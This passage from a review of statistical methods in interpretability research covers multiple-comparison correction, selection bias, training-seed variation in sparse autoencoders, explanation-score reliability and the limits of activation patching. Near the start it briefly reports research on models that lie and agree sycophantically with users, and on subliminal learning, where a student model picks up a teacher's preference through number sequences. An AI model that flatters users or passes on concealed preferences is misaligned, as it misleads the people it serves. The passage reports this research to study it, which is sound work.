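Several interpretability papers from 2026 use BH. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests a circuit that lying appears to share with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. It uses three interventions in each of six models, and 14 of the 18 results were significant after correction. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of models trained on gene-activity data, corrects 95 confirmatory tests together, and 63 remained significant.

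The list of significant components can change between runs even after correction for multiple comparisons. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, patched 42 components of Qwen3.6-27B on a task that involves tracking objects as they are swapped. Four random assignments of donors to prompts gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components under the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. Only 14 components were significant in all four runs. Another 12 were significant in some runs, and ten of these were single heads with effects of 0.001 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The residual stream at the same layer had effects of 0.035 to 0.051 and was significant in every run.

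BH can work correctly and still produce this disagreement. At a 5% false discovery rate, a list of 20 components contains about one false positive on average, so most of the disagreement probably comes from small real effects that reach significance with some donors and not with others. Mazaheri knows of no other activation-patching work that reports this sensitivity to the choice of donors.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also doesn't show that an association is causal. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select latents whose activations were associated with a model's answers, then removed them on separate prompts. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which they chose afterwards as an illustration, removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while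 removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate (FDR) without p-values. The method creates a synthetic copy of each latent, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the label. A classifier receives both, and each latent's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. For any threshold t, a latent with no signal is as likely to score below −t as above t, so the number of scores below −t estimates how many of those above t are false positives.

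Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents on 4,096 film-review sentences and used knockoffs to select 129 at a target false discovery rate of 10%. The guarantee on that rate requires knockoffs that match the latents' joint distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but sparse-autoencoder activations are often exactly zero. One of the three highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of sentences. The actual false discovery rate could therefore differ from 10%. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the tested latents carry no relevant signal. This doesn't follow, because a test can miss weak signals.

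Other researchers leave some comparisons uncorrected and explain why. Mazaheri applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each sweep over components but not to single comparisons specified in advance. This is reasonable if each comparison answers its own question, although a paper with several such comparisons is still more likely to contain at least one false positive.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, give a different reason. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a preference for pandas, for example, writes number sequences, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer pandas too. They tested ten animals and several actors and politicians, usually with five training seeds each. They treat each animal or person as one replication of the broad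 claim that preferences transmit, and not as a separate hypothesis.

That argument works if the analysis tests the broad claim, treating each animal or person as one observation. The claim could fail that test, because in Qwen2.5-7B, students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. The argument doesn't cover claims about one entity picked from the results, such as the rise in mentions of Trump from about 0.06% to 78% of Qwen's answers. However, an effect that large would probably survive any correction.

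### Choices that nobody counted

Formal corrections cover only the tests a researcher counts. Trying every combination of 12 layers, three output measures and four prompt sets takes 144 analyses, as many as testing every head in GPT-2 small, even if the paper reports only one.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) shows how to account for some of these choices. The study looked for heads in Gemma 4 31B that copy words in English text and also matter for tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. Four heads that mattered for those tasks were all among the top 38 of 192 on a text-copying score. Four randomly chosen heads would all rank that high only 0.13% of the time. Bektursun then shuffled the scores across heads and, on each shuffle, took the best result from three attention scores and three cut-offs. This correction, which applies the maximum-statistic idea to choices of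 analysis, raised the p-value from 0.0013 to 0.0133.

The shuffling test did not account for the choice to leave out one head. Five heads had ranked first or second in importance on at least one task, but Bektursun left out the fifth, which ranked only 114th on text copying. Bektursun gives a separate p-value of 0.006 for four hits out of five. Also correcting for the three scores and three cut-offs would raise this to roughly 0.05, which is much weaker evidence than 0.0013.

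### Why the largest effects are overestimated

Correction limits false positives, but the estimated effects of the selected heads are still too large on average. If all 144 heads had a true effect of zero and their estimates were independent, each with a standard error of 0.05, the largest estimate would average about 0.13. For 32,491 edges, it would average about 0.21.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies this selection bias in rankings of language models, where sorting by score favours lucky results as well as good models. The bias remains even with a fixed set of models and a single run of a held-out test. It would also inflate a safety score if developers reported the best of many candidate probes.

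The amount of exaggeration depends on how much the true effects vary compared with the noise. If true effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and each estimate has standard error s, the expected true effect behind an estimate x is

x · τ²/(τ² + s²)

With s = 0.05, the true effect is on average half the estimate when τ = 0.05 and 99% of the estimate when τ = 0.5. The formula fits poorly when a few heads have large effects and the rest have almost none, which is common in circuits, but the largest effects still need little adjustment and those just above the cut-off need the most.

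Strict thresholds make the problem worse for weak heads. Suppose a head has a true effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.05. To pass a Bonferroni-corrected test over 144 heads, its estimate must reach 0.18. That happens about 6% of the time, and the estimate is then at least 79% too high.

### Confirmation on new prompts

Testing the selected heads on fresh prompts removes the bias, because the luck that helped a head get selected doesn't carry over. The correction is also milder, because a researcher who selects five heads on one set of prompts and tests them on another has only five tests to correct for, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.00035.

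*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used separate prompts to select and test heads in GPT-2 small on a word-copying task. Huang removed each of the 144 heads on 100 prompts and selected the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct word. On 100 other prompts, removing one of these heads reduced it by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). The average reduction was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. None of these sets matched the selected heads. The two halves of the data ranked all 144 heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.974), so luck played little part in the selection.

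Huang also tested a more specific claim, that removing the five heads hurt copying more than it hurt arithmetic, relative to removing random heads. This claim didn't hold up, since the difference between the tasks was 0.139 (p = 0.078) and fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a single larger run with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance.

Searching larger models may require several stages. *ObserverBench* (2026) began with 784 heads, ranked them by how strongly they attended to the relevant word, and ablated only the top 32 on separate prompts. The study then selected eight heads by the lower limit of a bootstrap interval, which penalises noisy estimates. On 256 further prompts, ablating the eight had a much larger effect than ablating control heads from the same layers.

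Effects don't always shrink on new data. Mazaheri chose a layer and a head using 25 examples, then kept them fixed. The main patching effect was 0.400 on those examples and 0.364 on 55 new ones, while a second effect rose from 0.120 to 0.218. As Mazaheri points out, testing on new examples can't validate the choice of layer, since a different screen might have picked another one. The held-out test also no longer confirms the result if the researcher looks at the outcome, changes the selection and tests again on the same prompts.

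### Is any effect exactly zero?

A more basic objection to most of these corrections is that they limit false positives, which in a test against zero can occur only when the true effect is exactly zero. Nearly every head writes to the residual stream in a way that later layers read, so replacing its output almost always shifts the logits slightly. With enough prompts, nearly everything becomes significant. For example, a component with a mean effect of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would have an 80% chance of passing a Bonferroni-corrected test over 144 components with about 7,800 prompts.

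Mazaheri tested whether heads attended more to a passage when the task required information from it. Under Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 94 of 96 heads were significant, and Mazaheri calls the correction "uninformative".

Some effects are exactly zero. In GPT-2, patching a word position before the first difference between two prompts changes nothing, because the activations there are identical. A test against zero can also establish an effect's direction, which is useful because some edge scores change sign from one sample to the next. But significance alone is little evidence that a component is important.

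Researchers can instead test against a minimum effect δ, which they choose before seeing the results. The null hypothesis becomes |μ| ≤ δ, and for a positive estimate x the test statistic is

(x − δ)/standard error

Suppose the minimum effect δ is 0.036, which is 1% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task. The component with a mean effect of 0.001 would become less likely to pass the test as more prompts were added. A head with an estimated effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.01 would be 6.4 standard errors above the minimum. Holm and BH work on the resulting p-values as usual. This approach could miss several heads that are each below the minimum but matter a great deal together.

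A matched control compares a head's effect with that of comparable heads instead of with zero. Because researchers can remove most heads without measurable loss, *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) argues that a single unmatched random baseline is uninformative. Controls can also overturn a finding. In the gene-activity study, removing up to 50 of the top-ranked heads for gene regulation had no significant effect, while removing random heads did.

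Comparing each head with all the others on the same prompts doesn't work, because about seven of 144 heads will always be in the top 5%. Selecting heads on one set of prompts and comparing them with controls on another, as Huang did, shows that the difference is repeatable. Even a very small difference can be repeatable, so the paper still has to report its size.

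## Variation across training seeds, dictionaries and scoring pipelines

An interval computed over prompts applies to only one training run, because every prompt went through the same weights. In a second run, the same function might have developed in a different layer or not at all.

In benchmark scores, variation between training seeds can be larger than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe and changed only the seed, which set some initial weights and the order of the training data. Sampling error on the 1,000-question test was ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between runs was about twice as large. If that variation is ±6.8 points, the total error for a claim about the recipe is √(3.4² + 6.8²), or ±7.6 points. Adding more test questions could not reduce it below ±6.8.

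What a researcher has to repeat depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This head in this model matters for sentences of this kind | The draw of prompts and counterfactuals |
| Models trained this way develop such a head | Training the model |
| This layer has a separate feature for this concept | Training the sparse autoencoder |
| This description fits this latent | The choice of example texts, and the models that write and score the description |
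| One autoencoder design gives more interpretable latents than another | Training both designs, and scoring them |

A paper that reports "five seeds" therefore has to state what the seeds changed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), for example, used eight extra seeds to draw new sets of random control heads to ablate in two existing models. The results had a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points in OLMo 1B but varied widely in Pythia 1B. These repeats test how reliable the control is, but neither model was retrained.

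### Language models trained again from scratch

Most evidence on retrained language models comes from Pythia, because its developers released nine training runs for several small sizes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used these runs to study attention heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. Trott ran each model on ten stories of about 1,000 words and calculated how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

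These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). A single curve fitted to the strongest head in all 36 runs explained 95% of the variance. The correlation over training averaged 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. The agreement on timing is more convincing than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly.

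The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar pattern for heads that help Pythia-14M disambiguate words. The ability developed similarly in all the runs, but the layers containing the key heads differed from run to run.

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore can't match heads across runs by number and need another way to decide whether two runs contain "the same" head. Trott proposes comparing what the heads do, when they develop, where they are, which other parts of the model they work with and which region of weight space they occupy. The study of preceding-token heads covers only timing and position. It measured attention patterns and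 didn't test whether the heads affect the output.

Differences in weights are a poor guide to differences in mechanism. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes two heads in a small transformer whose removal increased the loss by less than 0.0001. The weights of such heads differ between seeds because training doesn't push them towards the same values, but these differences barely affect behaviour. Some findings replicate well when researchers compare functions instead. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the main results about induction circuit components held across five seeds.

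The outputs of retrained models can differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged, and later slowly converged again, except for the smaller models, which never did. Reconvergence was faster in larger models. Predictions agreed more reliably for frequent and function words than for rare and content words. Findings about rare words may therefore transfer less well between runs, although the study compared outputs, not circuits.

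A handful of runs can also miss outliers. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated Pythia-style training was broadly stable but produced some clear outliers. If one run in ten is an outlier, there is a 73% chance that three runs will include none, and a 39% chance that nine runs will.

### Claims about a single model

None of this variation matters if the claim is only about one model. A company that wants to know how its deployed model refuses harmful requests needs evidence about that model's weights, and results from other training runs would neither confirm nor refute the finding. Trott agrees that generalisation is not a concern in such cases, but argues that most interpretability research aims at general claims.

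This objection is a good one and applies to much safety work. Accepting it also spares developers from having to retrain a large model as a test, which few could afford because retraining costs about as much as the original training. But the objection applies only while the weights stay the same. After further fine-tuning, the company has to check the finding again or show that such findings usually still hold afterward.

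Many papers on GPT-2 small are harder to defend this way, because few people care about that model for its own sake. *Position* (2026) points out that when researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it exists in a model trained from another seed. Even for a single deployed model, any tool that has to be trained also depends on a random seed.

### Sparse autoencoders trained again on the same activations

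A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active latents at a time, each of which adds a fixed direction. Researchers call the full set of latents a dictionary. If the latents are the model's own features, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should learn them too.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported, based on two seeds, that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual latents and found much less agreement. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the initial weights.

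Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the latents in one dictionary with those in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the pairing once on the encoder weights, which detect a feature, and once on the decoder weights, which write it back. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

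Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on Pythia-160M with different random seeds and found that only 42% of the latents were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸), so some latents must recur very often and others hardly ever.

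Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this split in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, and again only the initial weights differed. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This share averaged about 0.75. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

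The autoencoder's design made a large difference. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, ReLU autoencoders penalise the total activation, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
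| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The average of 0.75 is also the expected overlap between two dictionaries, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The method of pairing latents explains little of the gap, because both papers got nearly the same matches with an alternative method. But Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more, and the GPT-2 dictionaries were half the size of theirs. They also required the encoder weights to match and studied a different model and a different kind of layer.

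Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But unstable latents matter less than stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

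Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable latents are often different descriptions of the same thing. If several features lie in one plane, many sets of directions describe that plane equally well, and the seed determines which set the autoencoder learns. They tested this on artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that shared a plane. Latents for the independent features reappeared almost every time, and those for the other 20 only about 25% of the time.

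In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs spanned similar regions. But those regions had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions. Regions that large overlap substantially regardless of what they contain, so this is weaker evidence than the artificial example.

Checking whether a latent reappears in another dictionary is useful because unstable latents can look convincing. Paulo and Belrose found a latent that responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the other dictionary had no close match. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting latents were stable, though their automatic descriptions could still score highly.

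Agreement between dictionaries can also mislead if they share a seed. One study matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that all the autoencoders had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped produce the good matches.

A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a concept. If a latent appears in 25% of training runs, a single dictionary will miss it 75% of the time, and five dictionaries will all miss it 24% of the time. Someone searching for a concept should look through every latent from several runs. To describe a layer in general, it makes more sense to keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most frequently recurring latents and tuned them briefly, and these dictionaries explained almost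 as much variance as ordinary ones.

### What three seeds can show

Few studies train 96 autoencoders, and many comparisons use only three. For n independent runs with standard deviation s, the 95% t interval for the mean has a half-width of t·s/√n, where the multiplier t is larger for smaller samples.

| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
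| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.47 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the 95% confidence interval. A range of ± one standard deviation over three seeds is much narrower than a 95% interval and contains the true mean only about 77% of the time.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports results in this form. The paper's design, SASA, lets a group of latents represent one feature. The paper compares SASA with three other designs on absorption, which occurs when a concept's main latents are weak or inactive and other latents represent it instead. Lower scores are better. The table gives each design's average score for concepts such as weekdays and months, with the intervals that three seeds imply if results are normally distributed.

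| Design | Absorption, mean ± standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% ± 18.0 | 8% to 97% |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% ± 1.4 | 52% to 59% |
| Matryoshka | 46.4% ± 3.6 | 37% to 55% |
| SASA | 23.9% ± 4.4 | 13% to 35% |

SASA's advantage over Matryoshka is 22.5 points, with an interval of roughly 13 to 32, so three seeds are enough to establish it. The advantage over TopK is larger, at 28.8 points, but its interval runs from about −13 to 70, so the data can't rule out that TopK is just as good.

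The standard deviations are even less certain. With three seeds, the true value could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate, so BatchTopK's 1.4 is compatible with a true standard deviation of almost 9. If two designs had the same true standard deviation, their three-seed estimates would still differ by a factor of three or more 20% of the time. The gap between BatchTopK's 1.4 and SASA's 4.4 therefore doesn't show that BatchTopK is more consistent.

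### Scores for automatic explanations

Dictionaries contain too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models. An explainer model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description of the latent. A scorer model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active, and the accuracy of those predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

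van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much these scores depend on the pipeline. They studied one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 latents per experiment, and varied one thing at a time:

- **Corpus:** the example texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** each of five draws took ten texts at random from the 100 that activated the latent most.
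- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the description.
- **Wording:** they scored three paraphrases of each description as well as the original.
- **Design:** they compared three types of autoencoder.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer, so the results don't include variation between scorers.

The study used four scores. Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Detection measures how well the scorer separates texts that activate the latent from texts that don't, where 0.5 is chance. Fuzzing tests whether marked words in a text fit the description, and purity measures whether the most activating texts express the described concept.

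Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. At 1, each latent gets the same score every time it is scored. Near 0, two scores for the same latent differ about as much as scores for two different latents. A high value is desirable here because a score should depend on the latent, although it is a nuisance among tokens from one response. The table gives the values for Pythia-160M.

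| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

A common guideline counts values below 0.5 as poor. Low values for the corpus may be partly legitimate, since computer code contains little that would activate a latent for legal language. Low values for the draw are more worrying because the draw is an arbitrary choice.

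A stable average can hide changes in individual scores. The average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, but the scores of individual latents were largely reshuffled. One cause may be that each detection score is based on only 20 texts, so it can change only in steps of about 0.05, which is nearly as large as the standard deviation between latents.

One latent in Pythia-160M received almost the same description in every draw, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was always 0.650, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, a variation that comparing the descriptions would not have revealed.

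Average simulation scores varied widely across the five draws, in a pattern that suggests a flaw in the experiment. They were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus-8B. If each latent had received its own random texts, an average over more than 150 latents would barely have changed, and the two models wouldn't have shown the same pattern. Something common to each draw must have shifted all the scores. Perhaps each draw took texts from the same positions in every latent's list.

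Such shifts lower the intraclass correlation even when the order of the latents stays the same. The published averages and standard deviations imply that, without the shifts, the correlation for simulation would be about 0.12 instead of −0.02. That is still poor, and the ten highest-scoring latents in different draws overlapped no more than expected by chance.

The headline finding is that pipeline choices account for more of the variance than the design of the autoencoder. The shares for Pythia-160M were:

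| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| Draw | 50% | 20% | 11% | 63% |
| Explainer | 5% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Wording | 4% | 8% | 29% | 7% |
| Design | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On Apertus-8B, the share for design was also at most 3%, except for detection, where it was 15%. The paper's main text gives some different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of draws on simulation. The shares in each column add up to about 100% and leave nothing for differences between latents, so 50% can't mean half of all the variation in scores.

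The comparison with design is also limited, because the experiment used only one trained autoencoder per design for each model and so can't separate the effect of a design from the effect of its seed. The shares also depend on which conditions the researchers included, and adding computer code to the corpora probably raised the corpus's share. Still, a difference between two papers that used different texts is weak evidence that one design is better. Scoring both designs on the same corpus with the same sampling procedure would remove much of this variation.

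As a routine check, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw and requiring an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the lists of top latents of at least twice the level expected by chance. The overlap threshold is very lenient, since with 250 latents, two top-ten lists could pass while sharing fewer than one latent on average.

Averaging over several draws makes the scores more reliable. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k draws has

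k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For detection scoring on Pythia-160M, where r = 0.18, averaging five draws gives a reliability of 0.52, and reaching 0.75 takes 14 draws. For simulation scoring, where r is about 0.12, reaching 0.75 takes 22 draws.

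## Causal questions that larger samples cannot settle

Averaging over more prompts, draws or training runs brings an estimate closer to the quantity the experiment measures. If the question is about a different quantity, more data of the same kind won't answer it. Statisticians therefore separate estimation, which is learning a quantity from a finite sample, from identification, which is establishing whether even an unlimited sample would determine the answer.

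A single patching effect raises no identification problem because, as Méloux and colleagues note, researchers can compute a component's effect exactly for a given input and counterfactual by running the model. The problem arises when they use effects measured one component at a time to describe how several components work together.

### Two heads, two possible mechanisms

Suppose head A feeds head B. Let a and b be the amounts by which the heads' outputs differ from their normal values on some prompt. When A changes, B's output follows at half the rate, so b = a/2. Two mechanisms could produce the logit difference:

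additive: 3 + a + 2b

interacting: 3 + a + 2b + 2a(b − a/2)

| Intervention | a | b | Additive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A and let B respond | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch B | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A and hold B at its normal output | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch both | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The extra term is zero whenever b = a/2 or a = 0. Patching A alone always gives b = a/2, and patching B alone leaves a at 0, so the two mechanisms give the same result for every single-head measurement, whatever replacement values the researcher uses. A million more of these measurements would shrink the standard errors to almost nothing but still not show which mechanism is correct. Once A has changed, however, patching B lowers the logit difference by 2 under the additive mechanism and not at all under the interacting one.

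The example is a numerical version of one in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, where Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan work out which mechanisms one can distinguish using a set of interventions.

### How much single-site patching can miss

Kadu and colleagues first consider affine connections, in which B's output is a straight-line function of A's, as in the example. They allow any mechanism that is a polynomial of degree three or less in the components' outputs. With two components, such a polynomial has ten coefficients. Patching one component at a time fixes only seven combinations of them, which leaves 30% of the possibilities open. For k components and degree d,

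undetermined share = 1 − (1 + kd) / C(k + d, d)

where C(k + d, d) is the number of coefficients. With five components, 16 of 56 dimensions are determined and 71.4% are not. Patching the components jointly, with four values for each, would determine everything, but this takes 16 combinations for two components and 1,024 for five.

The percentages depend on the choice of degree three. With two components, the undetermined share would be 17% for degree two and 68% for degree ten. The percentages also count the terms a mechanism could contain, not the terms a real network uses, so patching five components separately doesn't necessarily miss 71.4% of their interactions.

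Connections in a transformer are usually curved, which limits the terms an experiment can miss. A missed term has to be zero at every point the experiment tests, and a low-degree polynomial can't be zero all along a strongly curved path. In idealised cases, only terms of degree five or more can go undetected after a normalisation step, and no polynomial term can go undetected after a softmax.

Kadu and colleagues then analysed 185 runs on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in which they patched the outputs of two attention layers. In no run did single-site patching miss a cubic interaction entirely. But for each run they fitted a straight line to B's response and worked out which interaction single-site patching would miss if B's response followed that line exactly. In 171 runs, this interaction was more than ten times as large, in mean square, when they patched both layers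 as when they patched one. In 180 runs, the ratio was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions.

Larger samples help with this weaker problem, but slowly. If the noise is equal and all other terms are known, a ratio of ten means that detecting the interaction takes about ten times as many single-site measurements as joint ones. On IOI, the median ratio was 60 in Qwen3-8B and 244 in GPT-2 small.

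These ratios show only how visible an interaction would be if one existed. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and they reduced each layer's output to a single number, which can hide interactions. The runs also share prompts and tasks. When they grouped runs by prompt, every run had a ratio above ten in only 28 of 38 groups.

### The four-point test

Researchers can check directly whether B's effect survives a change in A. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with A's output set to u and B's output forced to v, and let 0 stand for a head's normal output. Then calculate

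T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is zero if B has the same effect before and after A changes. In the example, T is 0 for the additive mechanism and 2 for the interacting one. Patching B alone gives the last two terms, so the test needs two extra runs, one with both heads patched and one with A patched while B stays at its normal output.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to two groups of heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Name mover heads, such as L9H9, copy the correct name to the output. Earlier S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. The team tested 12 pairs of heads on three prompts, with 256 combinations of replacement outputs in each run. After screening, 31 of the 36 runs remained. In the median run, T had a root mean square of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Individual combinations could be further off, and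 the worst one in each run had a median of 17.4%.

In the preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the median size of T in all eight templates was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the name mover's swing (the range of its effects over all the replacement values). The 0.10-logit limit was easy to meet because it was 14 times the original median. The 1% limit is more informative, but the swing was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so 1% of the swing is roughly 6.5% of a typical effect.

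Kadu and colleagues set both limits after seeing their first results. They still call the overall finding exploratory, because a third preregistered criterion, a comparison with control heads, remained unresolved. In most control runs, T was too close to the computer's rounding error to measure reliably.

The test also leaves out the main way these heads are thought to interact. S-inhibition heads change what the name movers write, but the test sets the name movers' output directly, so its result concerns only how the rest of the network combines the two outputs.

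### Interactions when other heads can respond

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure a different interaction by letting B's output change when they patch only A. Even the additive mechanism in the example has this kind of interaction. Patching A or B alone lowers the logit difference by 2, but patching both lowers it by 3 instead of 4, because part of A's effect passes through B. The same pair of heads can therefore show almost no interaction on the four-point test and a large one on this measure.

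On 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, patching heads L8H6 and L5H5 separately lowered the logit difference by 1.21 and 1.08, but patching both lowered it by only 1.79, less than the sum of 2.29. A joint effect can also exceed the sum. On the Greater-Than task, removing two early MLPs separately reduced performance by 0.374 and 0.517, while removing both reduced it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Each MLP apparently compensates in part when the other is missing.

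Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that patching all 144 heads lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from patching only the 26 heads in the published circuit. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 (95% interval ±0.08) when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched. The narrow interval around 1.44 is correct, but it covers only the effect with the circuit intact, so it cannot show that the effect can change sign.

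Comparing noising with denoising takes little compute and can reveal interactions. For a single head, the noising effect minus the denoising effect equals the interaction between that head and the rest of the network. L9H9 had an effect of 2.575 ± 0.073 under denoising and 0.294 ± 0.037 under noising, so its interaction was about −2.28.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this interaction vanishes if the counterfactual leaves either the head or its surroundings unchanged, or if their effects on the output add. Otherwise, its maximum size grows with the size of the changes to the head and its surroundings, and with the curvature of the later layers. Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions, and the data are broadly consistent with this. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads similarly when the counterfactual swapped the two names (rank correlation 0.919),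 but much less so when it replaced all the names (0.509).

The comparison can miss interactions with specific heads. L11H2's effect was about −0.36 in both directions, which suggests no interaction, but it became +0.24 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the three name movers.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for an exhaustive search of their circuits. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

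- **Circuit first.** They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. There were 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement their steps. They found 159 placements that passed every test in which they swapped activations between inputs. Both algorithms had placements that passed.

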